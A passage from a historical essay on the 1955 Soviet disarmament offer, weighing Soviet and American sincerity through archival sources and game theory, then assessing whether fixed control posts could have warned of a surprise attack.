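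Moscow held on to the Security Council veto for longer, and in April 1957 it still wanted the control organ to work within the Council's framework. This shows a limit on what the Soviet Union would accept, but it is weak evidence that Moscow wanted the talks to fail. The Soviet Union was usually outvoted in the United Nations, so it had an ordinary reason to keep its veto. The United States would also have kept its veto under the treaty.

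The propaganda reading fits the Soviet declaration of November 1956 much better than it fits the May 1955 proposal. Moscow issued the declaration while Soviet troops were in Budapest, and proposed going on to abolish armed forces completely. NATO (1956) judged that the declaration's general proposals followed "the usual pattern of Soviet propaganda moves". In May 1955 Moscow had no comparable scandal to distract people from.

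### Bulganin's remark and the pamphlet

Bulganin's remark in Warsaw about controllers without control sounds like a confession. One could read it as a promise to his allies that the inspectors would be harmless.

Clemens and Griffiths read it differently, and they are probably right. In their account, he was repeating the proposal's own argument about hidden bombs, which Moscow had published the evening before, so he was not revealing anything. The argument also applies much less to the control posts, which were meant to detect troop movements.

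The remark adds to the doubts about the call to abolish nuclear weapons by the end of 1957, since Bulganin apparently did not think anyone could check that it had been done.

The New York pamphlet was clearly meant to promote the proposal. Its cover lists, in order, the end of the cold war, the ban on atomic weapons, strict control, and disarmament, and mentions neither foreign bases nor hidden weapons. A library catalogue entry for *Soviet Union proposes peaceful co-existence* names no author or publisher, so it is unclear whether the Soviet government issued it. Whoever printed it kept the awkward passage on hidden weapons.

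Publishing the proposal on the evening of 10 May is more suspicious, because the delegates were supposed to be negotiating in private and terms are harder to trade away once they are public. But a government that wants a treaty also has reason to win over foreign voters. And if Moscow wanted to embarrass the West, it is hard to explain why Soviet newspapers then made so little of the American reservation.

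### What Khrushchev told the Central Committee

All of this evidence comes from outside the Soviet leadership. Bloomfield and colleagues, writing in 1965, had little other evidence and could not interview the people involved. Thirty years later, a Moscow archive received transcripts of the Central Committee's plenums, or full meetings, for a newly opened collection. In one of them, *Central Committee Plenum of the CPSU Ninth Session, Concluding Word*, Khrushchev (1955) explained the change of policy to party officials behind closed doors on 12 July 1955, six days before the summit.

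The speech was mainly an attack on Molotov. Khrushchev criticized him over Yugoslavia and accused him of delaying the Austrian treaty, then turned to disarmament as another example of bad policy. He said the Soviet Union had long been wrong to propose that every country cut its forces by one third. If "we" had six million soldiers and "they" had three million, the cuts would leave us with four million and them with two. "Who will make such an agreement?" he asked. He said the other side would send the Soviet Union to the devil and would have convincing arguments for doing so.

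This kind of proposal, he continued, gave the imperialists "trump cards" with which to decline, and "we will look like opponents of disarmament". Western rulers also raised the subject of disarmament, because their own peoples pressed them to. The leadership had therefore decided to "knock all of the trumps out of the hands of the imperialists" by proposing a level for each country that took account of its territory, population and other conditions. He said this allowed Moscow to take the initiative.

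This document is the strongest known documentary evidence for the propaganda reading. Khrushchev, the party leader, was speaking in secret to his own side, and every reason he gave for the concession was about winning the argument with the West. He did not say that a smaller army would save money or that a ceiling on American forces would make the Soviet Union safer.

His formula also let Moscow use the Soviet Union's large territory and population to argue for a bigger army than the United States. The May text gave both countries the same range, but they could have ended up at different points within it.

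But Khrushchev was talking only about force levels, as was Bulganin when he discussed disarmament at the plenum. Khrushchev did not mention the control posts, the test ban or the passage on hidden weapons. One could extend his reasoning to the posts, since the best Western argument against Soviet plans had always been their lack of inspection, but that would be a guess about what he might have said.

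Even on force levels, the Soviets could have wanted both the initiative and an agreement. The "trump" gave the West a good reason to refuse. Removing it would make refusal more embarrassing but also acceptance more likely. Western officials used the same language that month. The chairman at the NATO meeting congratulated the West on having "gained the initiative" by proposing the summit, and this does not prove that the summit was a sham.

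Khrushchev's comments on Austria in the same speech are a useful comparison. He likened the Austrian question to an egg going bad, because the Soviet Union would soon get nothing for settling it. He suggested that an earlier settlement might have affected the Paris agreements, and a voice from the hall added that there would have been no agreements. The Austrian treaty was partly a manoeuvre against NATO, as these remarks suggest, but Soviet troops did leave Austria. Party officials probably also found it easier to accept a concession that their leader described as a blow to the imperialists.

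By his figures, an army of six million would have had to release 4.5 million men to come down to 1.5 million under the new position, instead of two million under the old proposal. The New Republic estimated the actual forces at the end of 1954 at 4.5 million Soviet and 3.2 million American troops. On that estimate, the Soviet Union would have released 3 million men and the United States 1.7 million. Moscow could have made a less drastic offer and still looked reasonable, but it accepted the West's own ceiling and so took a real risk that the West would agree.

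### The altered telegram to Malik

Khrushchev then accused Molotov of disobeying the Presidium. Bulganin had given a fuller account on 9 July. He said Gromyko had spent a month in London reporting that a one-third cut was ideal, which Bulganin called "stupidity". In March the Presidium rejected the foreign ministry's position and decided to agree with the West on levels.

Molotov's telegram to London passed on the decision but added that, if anyone asked what "agreed levels" meant, the Soviet delegate was to say a reduction of one third. The leaders discovered this when they read a message from Malik saying he was still arguing for one third. Bulganin remembered Molotov calling it an oversight. In Khrushchev's version, Molotov said he had given correct instructions and the coded message had been wrong. The Presidium gave Molotov a warning.

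Under the altered instructions, Malik would have used Western terms without conceding anything. That might have satisfied the Soviet leaders if they had cared only about appearances, at least until a Western delegate questioned him. Instead, they reprimanded the foreign minister, and on 10 May Malik offered specific numbers.

If Molotov altered the telegram on purpose, the change is also evidence that the concession was real. The year before, he had recommended that the Soviet Union offer to join NATO, although he expected a refusal. He would have had little reason to weaken the new offer on force levels if he thought it was another such gesture, so he may have worried that the West would accept.

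The mistake could also have been innocent. Bulganin complained that Soviet diplomats had been "chewing" on one third for years, and an official may have explained the new phrase in the old way. The story comes only from Molotov's accusers, who told it at a meeting where they were trying to discredit him. Speakers at plenums could also edit their remarks before the transcript circulated. But Khrushchev and Bulganin agreed on the main facts, and Molotov attended the meeting where they gave their accounts.

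### The Soviet records that would settle it

The most useful document would be the Presidium's decision to approve the 10 May proposal, with the foreign ministry's covering note. Molotov's note about joining NATO shows that such papers could be frank about the answer Moscow expected. Malik's instructions would also help, especially any on what he could concede if the West accepted most of the plan. The March decision and the altered telegram would show whether Khrushchev and Bulganin described them fairly.

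In 1959, the Presidium approved Khrushchev's proposals for unilateral Soviet steps to reduce tension (*CC CPSU Presidium Decision, 'About Further Steps in the Struggle for Reduction'*, Wilson Center Digital Archive). He opens his memorandum to the Presidium, in the same archive, by expressing satisfaction that the Soviet Union had "seized good positions" in the world. He thought that even people who did not want disarmament could not openly oppose the latest Soviet plan, because the public liked it. But the memorandum was about further steps to reduce arms, so he was considering both public opinion and actual reductions in 1959, and he may well have been doing so in 1955.

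The *Memorandum from the Soviet Government to the Chinese Government* (1957, Wilson Center Digital Archive), a private account of the Subcommittee talks, says that the Soviet delegation would try to create an atmosphere for serious discussion. This is mild evidence of good faith, but Moscow wrote it nearly two years after the offer, to an ally it had reason to reassure.

The two plenum speeches are the main published evidence from inside the leadership for 1955. The March and May decisions do not seem to be available in English, though they may be in print in Russian. Even those decisions might not show how seriously Moscow took the control posts, since the proposal explained their purpose but gave few practical details. Historians would need the Soviet General Staff's papers from the spring of 1955 to judge that. A list of ports and airfields where officers could tolerate foreign observers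 would show that somebody in Moscow was preparing for the West to accept. If nobody consulted the military, the drafters probably did not expect to build the posts.

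## The case that Western governments did not want an agreement

Even a complete set of Soviet records could not show whether a treaty was possible, because that also depended on whether Washington wanted one. In *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s* (1990), Matthew Evangelista, a political scientist then at the University of Michigan, thought that by May 1955 little still divided the two sides on the essentials of a treaty. But after reading declassified American papers, he concluded that the United States did not favour an agreement at the time. If he was right, it hardly mattered whether the Soviet offer was sincere, because the United States was not going to test it.

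Some of these papers took a long time to become public. In 1982 American officials refused to release much of a memorandum that Defense Secretary Charles Wilson had sent Eisenhower on 28 June 1955. Evangelista obtained the full text only in July 1989.

### Prisoner's Dilemma and Deadlock

Evangelista used game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to make his argument. Suppose two governments must each decide whether to arm or disarm, and each ranks the four possible outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

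| Outcome, for one of the governments | Prisoner's Dilemma | Deadlock |
|---|---|---|
| It arms and its rival disarms | 4 | 4 |
| Both disarm | 3 | 2 |
| Both arm | 2 | 3 |
| It disarms and its rival arms | 1 | 1 |

In a single round of either game, a government does better by arming, whatever its rival does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, though, two governments that both arm get 2 each when they could have had 3, so both would gain from a treaty they could rely on. In Deadlock they get 3 each by arming, and a treaty would leave them worse off.

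The difference matters even more when the game is repeated. In a well-known strategy called Tit-for-Tat, a player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other side's previous move. Suppose the Soviet Union plays this way for ten rounds, with the rankings counted as points. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an American government that disarms every time earns 30 points, while one that arms every time earns 22 (4 in the first round and 2 in each of the other nine). It could gain a point over constant disarmament by arming only in the last round, so Tit-for-Tat works best when nobody knows which round is the last. In Deadlock, disarming every time earns 20 points and arming every time earns 31. The Soviet threat to resume arming does not deter the American government in this game, because it prefers both sides arming to both disarming.

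Unilateral concessions also fail if the rival prefers an arms race to an agreement. In a strategy called GRIT (graduated reciprocation in tension reduction), a state announces and makes a series of concessions to convince a suspicious rival that it means no harm. Soviet behaviour in 1955 looked a lot like this, with the withdrawal from Austria, the return of Porkkala and the troop cuts. Such concessions work by correcting the rival's misjudgment of the other side's intentions, so they can help only if the rival wants an agreement.

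One unwilling government can prevent an agreement, even if the other wants one. An unwilling government is also hard to identify from outside, because it has good reason to tell the public that it wants disarmament.

Nearly all the American evidence is hard to interpret because a government can prefer mutual disarmament and still refuse a treaty if it expects to be cheated. In the Prisoner's Dilemma column, an honest treaty is worth 3 and a treaty the rival secretly breaks is worth 1. If the government thinks the chance of cheating is more than one half, signing is worth less than the 2 it gets from arming. Its refusal looks the same as a refusal in Deadlock, but better inspection could change its mind, whereas in Deadlock even perfect inspection would not help.

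### What officials thought before the offer

In a memorandum of June 1954, about a year before Malik spoke, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1954), the heads of the American armed services, reminded Wilson that they considered it "most unrealistic" to expect any disarmament agreement with Moscow to be anything but seriously harmful to American security.

The British, too, were willing to make tactical offers. According to a chronology in the Eisenhower Library, the State Department heard on Eden's behalf in 1954 that the West could propose a pause in nuclear tests "without risk of acceptance and with propaganda advantage". That spring, Molotov had recommended the Soviet offer to join NATO on much the same grounds. On 10 November Dulles accepted advice against proposing a test pause, and ten days later he talked the French premier out of proposing one at the General Assembly.

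On 4 January 1955 Dulles, Wilson and Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, met to review American policy. The State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Department of State, Washington, January 4, 1955* (1955) is probably the best source on what they thought. Robert Bowie, the State Department's head of planning, said the Defense Department's paper raised one basic issue, whether any disarmament at all was in the country's security interests for the foreseeable future; the paper's position was that it was not.

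That is almost a definition of Deadlock, but the reasons Defense officials gave were mixed. Robert Anderson, Wilson's deputy, feared that the Soviet Union would cheat. He expected the United States to keep a treaty more faithfully, and wanted no agreement without a control system that could not be evaded. But he also argued that if the United States disarmed, its industry would lose the ability to switch quickly to making weapons, which a totalitarian state could do more easily. An agreement would have had that effect even if Moscow observed it fully.

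General Herbert Loper, also from the Defense Department, argued that Moscow would accept serious inspection only after a radical change in its attitude to the rest of the world. He said it would be easier to look for such a change in other areas, such as an Austrian treaty, a unified Germany and support for free trade, and that agreements there would make disarmament follow "almost as a matter of course". The Soviet Union signed the Austrian treaty on 15 May, five days after its disarmament offer. This met only one of Loper's tests, though a fairly hard one. At the end of June, Wilson was still asking for political progress first.

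Another exchange comes close to an admission of bad faith. Gerard Smith of the State Department asked whether the group supported designing a plan to be "most unacceptable to the Soviet Union", an idea he attributed to Loper's paper. Wilson rejected this and said he wanted a plan that both countries could accept. Loper denied that he had meant an insincere or unfair plan, and Strauss agreed that they should make an honest effort. But Strauss had just pointed out that Moscow would be blamed for the lack of progress if it refused the plan he was presenting.

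Loper also attacked two positions that the United States still defended in public. He said that limits on the number of soldiers could produce only a temporary balance, which a totalitarian state could easily upset. He thought it dangerous to keep saying that the United States wanted to eliminate nuclear weapons, because nobody could account for all past production of nuclear material. American delegates nevertheless spent that spring in London urging both force ceilings and the abolition of nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union accepted force ceilings on 10 May, but the Pentagon had not believed in them since at least January.

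### Stassen's review

Eisenhower had appointed Stassen on 19 March to rethink the whole policy. Stassen presented his first report on 26 May to the National Security Council, the president's main forum for foreign and military policy. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 250th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955) shows that his first recommendation was for the United States to stop proposing the elimination of nuclear weapons.

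Stassen wanted to level off the arms race instead, by stopping the further development of bombers and missiles and setting up inspection against surprise attack. Governments would have to report troop movements, flights and submarine activity in advance, so that any unreported movement would be a warning. The first phase would be an agreement between only the United States and the Soviet Union. Both would take part in the inspection, rather than leave it to neutral countries as in Korea.

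Vice President Nixon asked about China, which the arrangement would leave out. Stassen thought the issue could wait five or possibly ten years. He said the United States would keep its great nuclear strength during that time, so it would not need to worry much if Moscow smuggled a few bombs to the Chinese.

No remark in the minutes mentions the Soviet plan, then sixteen days old, although Evangelista notes that Stassen's written report discussed it. Eisenhower mostly favoured the report. He wanted the controls to cover aircraft, submarines and missiles, and the inspectors to be able to put radar stations in any country. He also worried about leaks, saying that if the Russians learned what Washington was considering, they would treat it as their minimum and press for concessions "we could not envisage". This suggests that he expected to bargain, which does not fit Deadlock very well.

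The Joint Chiefs objected to the report in June, and Wilson endorsed their views in the memorandum that Evangelista later had declassified. The Council took up a revised version on 30 June. *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy 1955-1956* (Condit 1998), the Chiefs' official history, describes Eisenhower and Dulles arguing against Wilson and the Chiefs. Eisenhower said that a proposal to level off could serve as a basis for negotiation and would show whether Moscow had changed its position on inspection. Dulles warned that without progress the United States would risk losing its allies, and its overseas bases with them. Wilson wanted some real progress on political disputes first. Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, added that effective inspection would mean vast systems of policing and spying on both sides.

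Dulles also told the meeting that serious internal difficulties made the Soviet leaders want some reduction in arms. Two weeks later he questioned Soviet sincerity before the NATO ministers. He could have believed that Moscow wanted fewer soldiers and still distrusted its terms, but his private view was more favourable to the Soviet Union than the one he gave America's allies.

He said he supported Stassen because the plan would respond to the Soviet wish for reductions and at the same time effectively freeze American atomic superiority. The payoff table does not include this outcome, in which both sides stop while one is ahead. The men in Washington who favoured an agreement therefore favoured one that Moscow had a strong reason to refuse, because it would have stopped the Soviet missile and bomber programmes before they caught up.

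Eisenhower put off a decision and ordered another study of inspection. This was the unfinished review behind the American reservation of September.

Condit's account partly supports Soviet complaints about Open Skies. Eisenhower made that proposal on 21 July without formally consulting the Joint Chiefs, and eight days later Wilson asked them to turn it into a practical scheme. He told them to consider protection against surprise attack and the chance of obtaining other information "of great intelligence value". The outline they produced in August combined flights with observers at key locations. So although the Chiefs had rejected the Soviet plan of 10 May as a whole, they wanted something very like its control posts.

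### How many inspectors to ask for

During the autumn the size of the proposed inspection force became a problem. In October the Joint Chiefs estimated that full ground inspection would need 35,738 military personnel, but they began to doubt the figure almost at once and sent the plan back for cuts. Stassen's version in November needed between 20,000 and 30,000 people. By January the Joint Chiefs wanted only the first step, with no more than 1,000 inspectors.

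Lodge was alarmed when he read it. He wrote to Stassen in December that other delegations had liked combining Eisenhower's flights with Bulganin's posts, partly because this would intrude less on national sovereignty than earlier schemes. The new numbers were far higher than he had expected.

The letter also explains why the December resolution mentioned the Soviet control posts. Lodge attributed the large majority partly to the willingness to include British, French, Indian and Soviet ideas. He admitted that these ideas had cluttered the text with verbiage, but said it "was harmless and brought us many votes". He recommended accepting more such ideas in future if they were harmless. But he thought the resolution's passage on early disarmament did bring the United States "definitely nearer" to what Moscow had said it wanted on 10 May, and he urged Stassen to tell the Russians so.

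When the Council discussed Stassen's plan on 22 December, Eisenhower was surprised by the number of inspectors and doubted that the United States could seriously propose it. Stassen himself now said that such a force would be a virtual hostage of the Soviet Union, but five weeks later he defended a force of thirty to forty thousand before the Council.

The figures do not prove that anyone was trying to make an agreement impossible. Officers who had to guarantee warning of an attack from a country as large as the Soviet Union would naturally ask for many people. But by January, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 274th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1956), Dulles was predicting that the Soviet Union would "never, never agree" to inspection on this scale. He suggested that perhaps a thousand inspectors would be enough if they concentrated on bombers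 and missiles.

### Dulles on pretending

Stassen dined alone with Dulles on 30 December 1955. Dulles's *Memorandum of a Conversation* (1955) records Stassen as saying that his group was now convinced that no substantial disarmament would be in the American interest, and that the best goal was to stabilize forces at about their present level. Stassen said that going lower would be dangerous because the Soviet Union could rebuild its forces faster.

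Dulles replied that in that case they would have to think hard about how to present the policy. He said the government would soon have to stop "pretending that we were for reduction of armament" and finding reasons to delay.

This remark is the most damaging evidence in the American record. Dulles was describing his own government's conduct, and he recorded the remark himself the next day in a top-secret note. It does not establish that he had been pretending in May, when Stassen's group had been at work for only a few weeks. But it is hard to see how the policy he described could have led to the treaty that American delegates had been advocating in London.

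At the Council meeting of 26 January 1956, Stassen said that under his plan the United States would not eliminate its existing nuclear weapons, stop testing or make drastic cuts in its forces for about the next five years. He proposed reducing the forces from 2.8 million men to 2.5 million, but only once inspection aircraft were flying over the Soviet Union. He also offered to use all future nuclear production for peaceful purposes, perhaps two years after Moscow accepted inspection. The Joint Chiefs opposed even the modest troop cut until the inspection system had proved effective.

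Dulles thought world opinion would doubt that such a programme was genuine. He said disarmament proposals were probably "an operation in public relations", since real disarmament would have to wait until the Russians showed good faith. Meanwhile the United States "must seem to strive for it" or become isolated. Khrushchev had made a similar point in July, when he spoke to his Central Committee about taking trumps from the imperialists. Leaders in both capitals privately worried about appearing to oppose disarmament.

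Wilson offered a small change of wording in the Chiefs' papers as proof that they were trying hard. They had previously required any disarmament plan to "enhance" American security, and now required only that a plan "must not diminish" it. Under the new rule, the Chiefs could accept a treaty that left the country exactly as safe as the arms race did, which they would have rejected under the old one. As late as December 1955, Wilson had been applying the old rule to every step in arms control.

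### Fear of being cheated

The Western governments had a serious defence. Loper and Strauss had raised the problem of hidden stockpiles in January 1955, and Stassen's review began in March, both before the Soviet offer. The United States therefore did not invent the problem to escape a bargain that Moscow had unexpectedly accepted. It was also more honest to drop the promise to abolish the bomb than to keep it.

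The difficulty of finding hidden stockpiles explains much less about Western objections to the force ceilings. Inspectors who could not find a hidden bomb might still have been able to tell an army of 1.5 million from one of 4 million. The United States objected that the Soviet Union could recall its demobilized troops too quickly. This was a reasonable worry, but it had applied equally when the West proposed the ceilings.

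Much of the American reluctance also came from fear of betrayal rather than a preference for the arms race. According to U.S. State Department minutes, Eisenhower said on 10 February 1955 that recent conversations about disarmament reminded him of Carthage. The Romans had used false promises to persuade its citizens to hand over their weapons, then attacked as soon as they had them. Eisenhower preferred mutual disarmament but did not believe he could get it. He would have abolished nuclear weapons at once under a foolproof system, so he was not playing Deadlock.

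Eisenhower continued to press for some kind of agreement. In January 1956 he told the Council that the country was piling up weapons that would never make it safe, because "we do not know what else to do". He thought that even small steps might create confidence and make larger ones possible. David Tal's article *From the Open Skies proposal of 1955 to the Norstad Plan 1960* supports this more favourable picture. Tal argues that Eisenhower was ready to give up the all-or-nothing approach and proceed step by step, with American concessions to make the proposals more acceptable to Moscow. In Tal's view, this prepared the way for the later treaties on nuclear tests and proliferation.

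American officials did not all prefer mutual arming. The Joint Chiefs came closest to that position. Stassen wanted to freeze the balance at about its existing level, Dulles wanted to keep America's allies and its freedom to use nuclear weapons, and Eisenhower wanted real reductions if he could trust them. Evangelista makes a similar point against his fellow theorists. He thinks Tit-for-Tat leaves out the pressures for arming within each state because it treats the state as one player with one set of preferences, and that GRIT is mistaken in focusing mainly on how individual leaders perceive the enemy. The outcome depended on which group inside a government got its way, and in 1955 the American opponents of disarmament only had to prevent a decision.

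This suggests amending his argument. Washington behaved as though it were in Deadlock, but some of its leaders did so out of distrust. Better inspection might have won over Eisenhower, and perhaps Dulles, but probably not the Chiefs, who opposed even small cuts and had doubted for years that Moscow would keep any agreement.

### Whether there was a chance to miss

Some historians who have worked in both the British and the American archives agree with Evangelista that the West was reluctant, but disagree about how near the two sides were. They conclude that a settlement was never close, because the Western governments hesitated to commit themselves to any actual disarmament. They therefore reject Noel-Baker and Myrdal's view that 1955 was one of the best opportunities of the cold war. Citing British papers from early 1955 that treat the coming Western proposals as a test of Soviet sincerity,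 they argue that other scholars were wrong to describe those proposals as concessions made to reach agreement.

A proposal can be both a test and a real offer if the government making it is prepared to honour it. The British may have been prepared to do so, since they and the French put forward the compromise on the timing of the nuclear ban, and Nutting defended the old force levels well into 1956. Moscow passed a good part of the test when it accepted the force ceilings. If the West had wanted to know whether the Soviet Union was sincere, the sensible response was to ask how inspectors would check those ceilings. Instead, the United States withdrew them, so the test produced no result.

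Evangelista and the archival historians disagree less than they appear to about how close the two sides were to an agreement. Evangelista was comparing the terms on the table, while the archival historians are judging whether the governments were willing to carry them out. He somewhat overstated how close the terms were, because the two sides remained far apart on what inspectors could see and who would punish violations. But the four Western governments could have spent the summer negotiating over these differences. By not doing so, they missed a chance to learn how far Moscow would move, more than a treaty that was ready to sign.

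It also follows that better diplomacy in London would not have been enough. Even if Wadsworth and Nutting had asked all the right questions about the 10 May plan, the American government would still not have been ready to sign. Someone in Washington, most plausibly Eisenhower, would first have had to overrule the Joint Chiefs, and on 30 June he ordered another study instead.

The Americans favoured the control posts more than any other part of the offer. Eisenhower told the Council in January 1956 that nobody would attack if the danger of surprise could be eliminated. He thought that combining aerial inspection with "the kind of ground inspection that the Russians had been talking about" would probably achieve this. The Chiefs had included ground observers in their own plan. Unlike disarmament, an effective arrangement for warning of an attack could be expected to benefit both governments.

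## Whether fixed control posts could have warned of an attack

The value of the control posts depended on the kind of attack. Calling up reservists and moving them across a continent by train would have been hard to hide from observers at a main railway junction. If bombers were already fuelled and their crews rested, observers might have had only a few hours' warning, and only if they were at the right airfield.

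American intelligence agencies estimated how much warning they could expect without any control posts, which gives a baseline for judging what the posts would have added. On 1 July 1955, seven weeks after Malik presented the offer, they agreed on a top-secret estimate, the CIA's *Probable Intelligence Warning of Soviet Attack on the US Through Mid-1958* (1955). Two years later they replaced it with the CIA's *Probable Intelligence Warning of Soviet Attack on the US* (1957). The table gives the main figures from both estimates, and the last column adds the type of post most likely to have helped.

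| Kind of Soviet attack | Warning expected in 1955 | Warning expected in 1957 | Most useful post |
|---|---|---|---|
| After full mobilisation | At least 30 days, possibly four to six months | A few weeks | Railway junction |
| On Western Europe, using troops already in place | About a week, but anything from a few hours to ten days | From none to seven days | Railway junction, highway |
| Large bomber attack on the United States | 18 to 24 hours, if noticed (450 aircraft) | 4 to 8 hours, if noticed (800 aircraft) | Airfield |
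| Smaller bomber attack | Little or none (250 aircraft) | Probably none (up to 300 aircraft) | Airfield |
| Guided missiles | None | Improbable | None of the four |

The analysts thought they could detect Soviet military preparations, but doubted that they could establish intent or timing without a spy high in the Soviet command. Observers at a railway station would not have changed that, because watching trains would not have shown them what orders the forces had been given.

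### Railway junctions, highways and ports

The Soviet army moved by rail. A Soviet military article of February 1962 in the CIA's files cites Lenin's view that modern war without railways is an empty phrase. It says the transport system would be expected to support the missile forces, air defences and first wave of troops from the start, while also carrying everyone and everything needed for mobilisation. Observers at a junction could have counted those trains. They might also have noticed tanks under tarpaulins or ordinary passenger services missing from the timetable.

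Western intelligence expected to notice a full mobilisation without the posts, so they would not have added much warning of one. They would have been more useful in the last month before an attack. Analysts expected to receive less information between about thirty and ten days beforehand, when Soviet security would be tightest and the remaining preparations easiest to hide. Observers at the posts could have kept reporting during that period, unless Moscow stopped them.

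Soviet troops in East Germany could have attacked without mobilising, after roughly fifteen days of preparation. According to the CIA, about two weeks before an attack they would probably have had to start sending large numbers of locomotives and wagons back to the Soviet border to fetch supplies and reinforcements. Soviet track is wider than Polish and German track, so goods had to change trains there, at a small number of transfer stations. A control post at one of these stations would probably have been the scheme's most valuable for warning of a land war in Europe.

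Posts on highways would have detected a later stage, when units left their barracks for positions near the front. That could have given a few days' warning or a few hours'. The biggest difficulty was that Soviet units also moved for training every April and again in September and October. The 1955 and 1957 estimates differ on whether summer or winter would give more warning, but both rank spring and autumn worst. An observer who had watched the same road for several years would at least have known how much movement was normal in April.

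A careful attacker could also have sent trains around the junctions. A Soviet article from 1975, also in the CIA's files, reports that construction of bypass lines around large cities and junctions was falling behind. These lines were meant to keep the railways running in wartime, but they would also have carried trains around any observers at the junctions. If bypasses were still missing twenty years after the offer, the junctions were bottlenecks in 1955.

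Observers at ports would have looked for warships leaving in unusual numbers. American analysts thought that submarines heading for their wartime stations might give up to two weeks' warning, and surface raiders up to ten days. But the Soviet text offered posts at "large ports", which did not necessarily include naval bases. By 1957 the analysts also believed that a few missile submarines could leave the northern and Pacific fleets without arousing much suspicion. Port observers could not have seen a bomb inside a crate, and the analysts were relying on a defector, a Soviet blunder or luck to learn of weapons smuggled into the United States.

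### Airfields, bombers and missiles

In 1955 the distance to the United States would have helped the observers. Most Soviet bombers could not reach it from their home bases. They would first have had to land and refuel at forward bases on the Kola Peninsula near Norway, or in Chukotka and Kamchatka in the far east, and even from the far north most would have been on one-way flights. The CIA counted eleven bases available for this refueling.

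The analysts thought that about 450 bombers could attack from these bases. If anyone noticed the preparations, they estimated, there would be 18 to 24 hours' specific warning before the bombers reached the American radar line. They thought that with extraordinary secrecy, about 250 might come with little or no warning.

Posts at the airfields would have helped most against this smaller attack. If 250 bombers were spread evenly over eleven bases, each would have about 23, which would be hard to hide from observers living beside the runway. Eleven teams could have covered every base on the CIA's list. Observers who saw the bombers land would have given less than the full 18 to 24 hours of warning, since that figure included the flight to the forward base. But the bombers still had to refuel, and even a few hours of warning would have let the United States get some of its own bombers into the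 air.

Since the Soviet offer did not specify which airfields would have control posts, Moscow could have complied by admitting observers to a civilian airport in Ukraine. A Western negotiator who wanted to test the offer's value should have asked for posts at the eleven airfields.

The advantage would not have lasted long either. The analysts expected flights to the forward bases to become routine by 1958, and bombers with longer range or in-flight refuelling to bypass those bases. In June 1957 they thought the Soviet Union could launch up to 300 bombers at once without giving any sign of it. Still, according to the CIA, no single flight to the forward areas had by then exceeded about fifty aircraft, so a sudden flight of a hundred would have been unusual enough for an observer to report.

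The posts could have given almost no warning of a missile attack, because a missile already on its launcher would not pass through a port, junction or airfield. In 1957 the analysts believed the Soviet Union had missiles with a range of up to 700 nautical miles. They had no reliable information on where the launching sites were, and did not expect warning once the weapons were in position. A post might have seen missiles being moved to the sites months earlier, but this would have indicated an arms build-up rather than an attack.

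Moscow had less reason than Washington to mind these gaps. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 324th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1957), Stassen told the Council in the spring of 1957 that the Soviet Union mainly feared an incident in Europe that escalated into nuclear war, while the United States mainly feared a surprise nuclear attack. Posts at junctions and on highways suited the Soviet concern quite well, but the American concern called for observers at airfields, which Moscow had just postponed to a later stage.

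### When the attacker knows where the posts are

The basic weakness of a fixed post is that the host country knows where it is. Suppose the country has 20 bomber bases, foreign observers live at 12 of them, and an attack needs 5. The country can launch the attack from 5 of the 8 unwatched bases without the observers seeing anything.

Now suppose that the attacker does not know which 12 bases have observers and picks 5 at random. The chance that the first is unwatched is 8 in 20, the chance that the next is also unwatched is 7 in 19, and so on:

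8/20 × 7/19 × 6/18 × 5/17 × 4/16 ≈ 0.0036

The observers see at least one of the five bases preparing in about 99.6 per cent of cases. The number of observers is the same as before, and the whole difference comes from what the attacker knows.

| Bases with observers, out of 20 | Chance of seeing an attack from 5 bases if the attacker knows the posts | Chance if the attacker does not know them |
|---|---|---|
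| 5 | 0 | 80.6% |
| 12 | 0 | 99.6% |
| 15 | 0 | 99.99% |
| 16 | 100% | 100% |

Five secret posts would therefore be better than fifteen known ones. Known posts would give no warning of this attack until there were sixteen of them, at which point they would always give warning because the four bases left unwatched would be too few for the attack.

The host government would know where any permanent post was. Inspectors could get an effect similar to secrecy by moving between bases, if they chose each new base at the last moment and the host had to let them in, but the 1955 offer did not allow for this.

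Known posts would still have made an attack harder to plan. With observers at 12 of the 20 bases, the attacker could launch unseen from only 8. If each base could handle 40 bombers, the attacker could send 320 unseen instead of 800. The 8 bases would also need extra fuel, crews and bombs, and foreign intelligence could concentrate on them instead of watching all 20. If the observers were at the best-placed bases, the attacker would have to use worse-placed ones to avoid being seen.

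Stassen met the same problem on a larger scale in 1957. The inspection zone he wanted covered the areas where about 75 per cent of Soviet forces were then stationed, but he admitted to the Council that Moscow could move them elsewhere. Moving an army out of the zone would have taken many trains, however, and bombers that left the far north would have been further from their targets.

### Getting the report out

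Observers who saw an attack coming would still have had to report it. In 1955 the CIA expected that it would be difficult to handle last-minute reports quickly enough, and in 1957 its analysts warned that a crisis could overload the communications channels. They were describing their own organisations, whereas a team at a Soviet airfield would have depended on its host for power, housing and permission to use a radio.

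The Soviet Union first described how it would staff the posts in November 1958, at the Geneva conference on surprise attack. Clemens and Griffiths report that it proposed 28 posts in the Warsaw Pact countries, 6 of them in the Soviet Union, and 54 in the territory of the Western alliances, 6 of them in the United States. Each post would have three or four officers from each side. The host country would provide the support staff and the chief of the post. The proposed sites included railway junctions, major ports and main roads, but no airfields.

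Six posts were few for a country of that size. With three officers from the other side at each post, a round-the-clock watch required each of them to work an eight-hour shift every day of the year, with no cover for illness or leave. Who commanded the post mattered even more, because a Soviet chief could have insisted on approving each message or sent the foreign officers to look at something else while an attack was being prepared.

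The usual remedy is to have each post report at fixed times, so that a missed report serves as a warning. This works better with several posts than with one. Suppose 12 posts each send a message every hour, and one message in a hundred fails by accident. At least one post will then be silent in about 11 per cent of hours, or two or three times a day, and headquarters will soon stop worrying about it. Three or more will fall silent in the same hour less than twice a year, which is rare enough to justify an alert, though a magnetic storm could silence several Arcticposts at once and make false alarms more frequent.

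The posts would have had some value even if the host shut them down. A government planning a surprise attack would have had to either leave the observers in place or expel them, and expelling them would itself have been a warning. But governments also expel foreigners out of anger or to frighten somebody. If Moscow had closed the posts in every quarrel over Berlin and reopened them a month later, the West would have learned to ignore closures. The 1955 text had no provision for what the other side could do if a post closed.

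### The inspection teams in Korea

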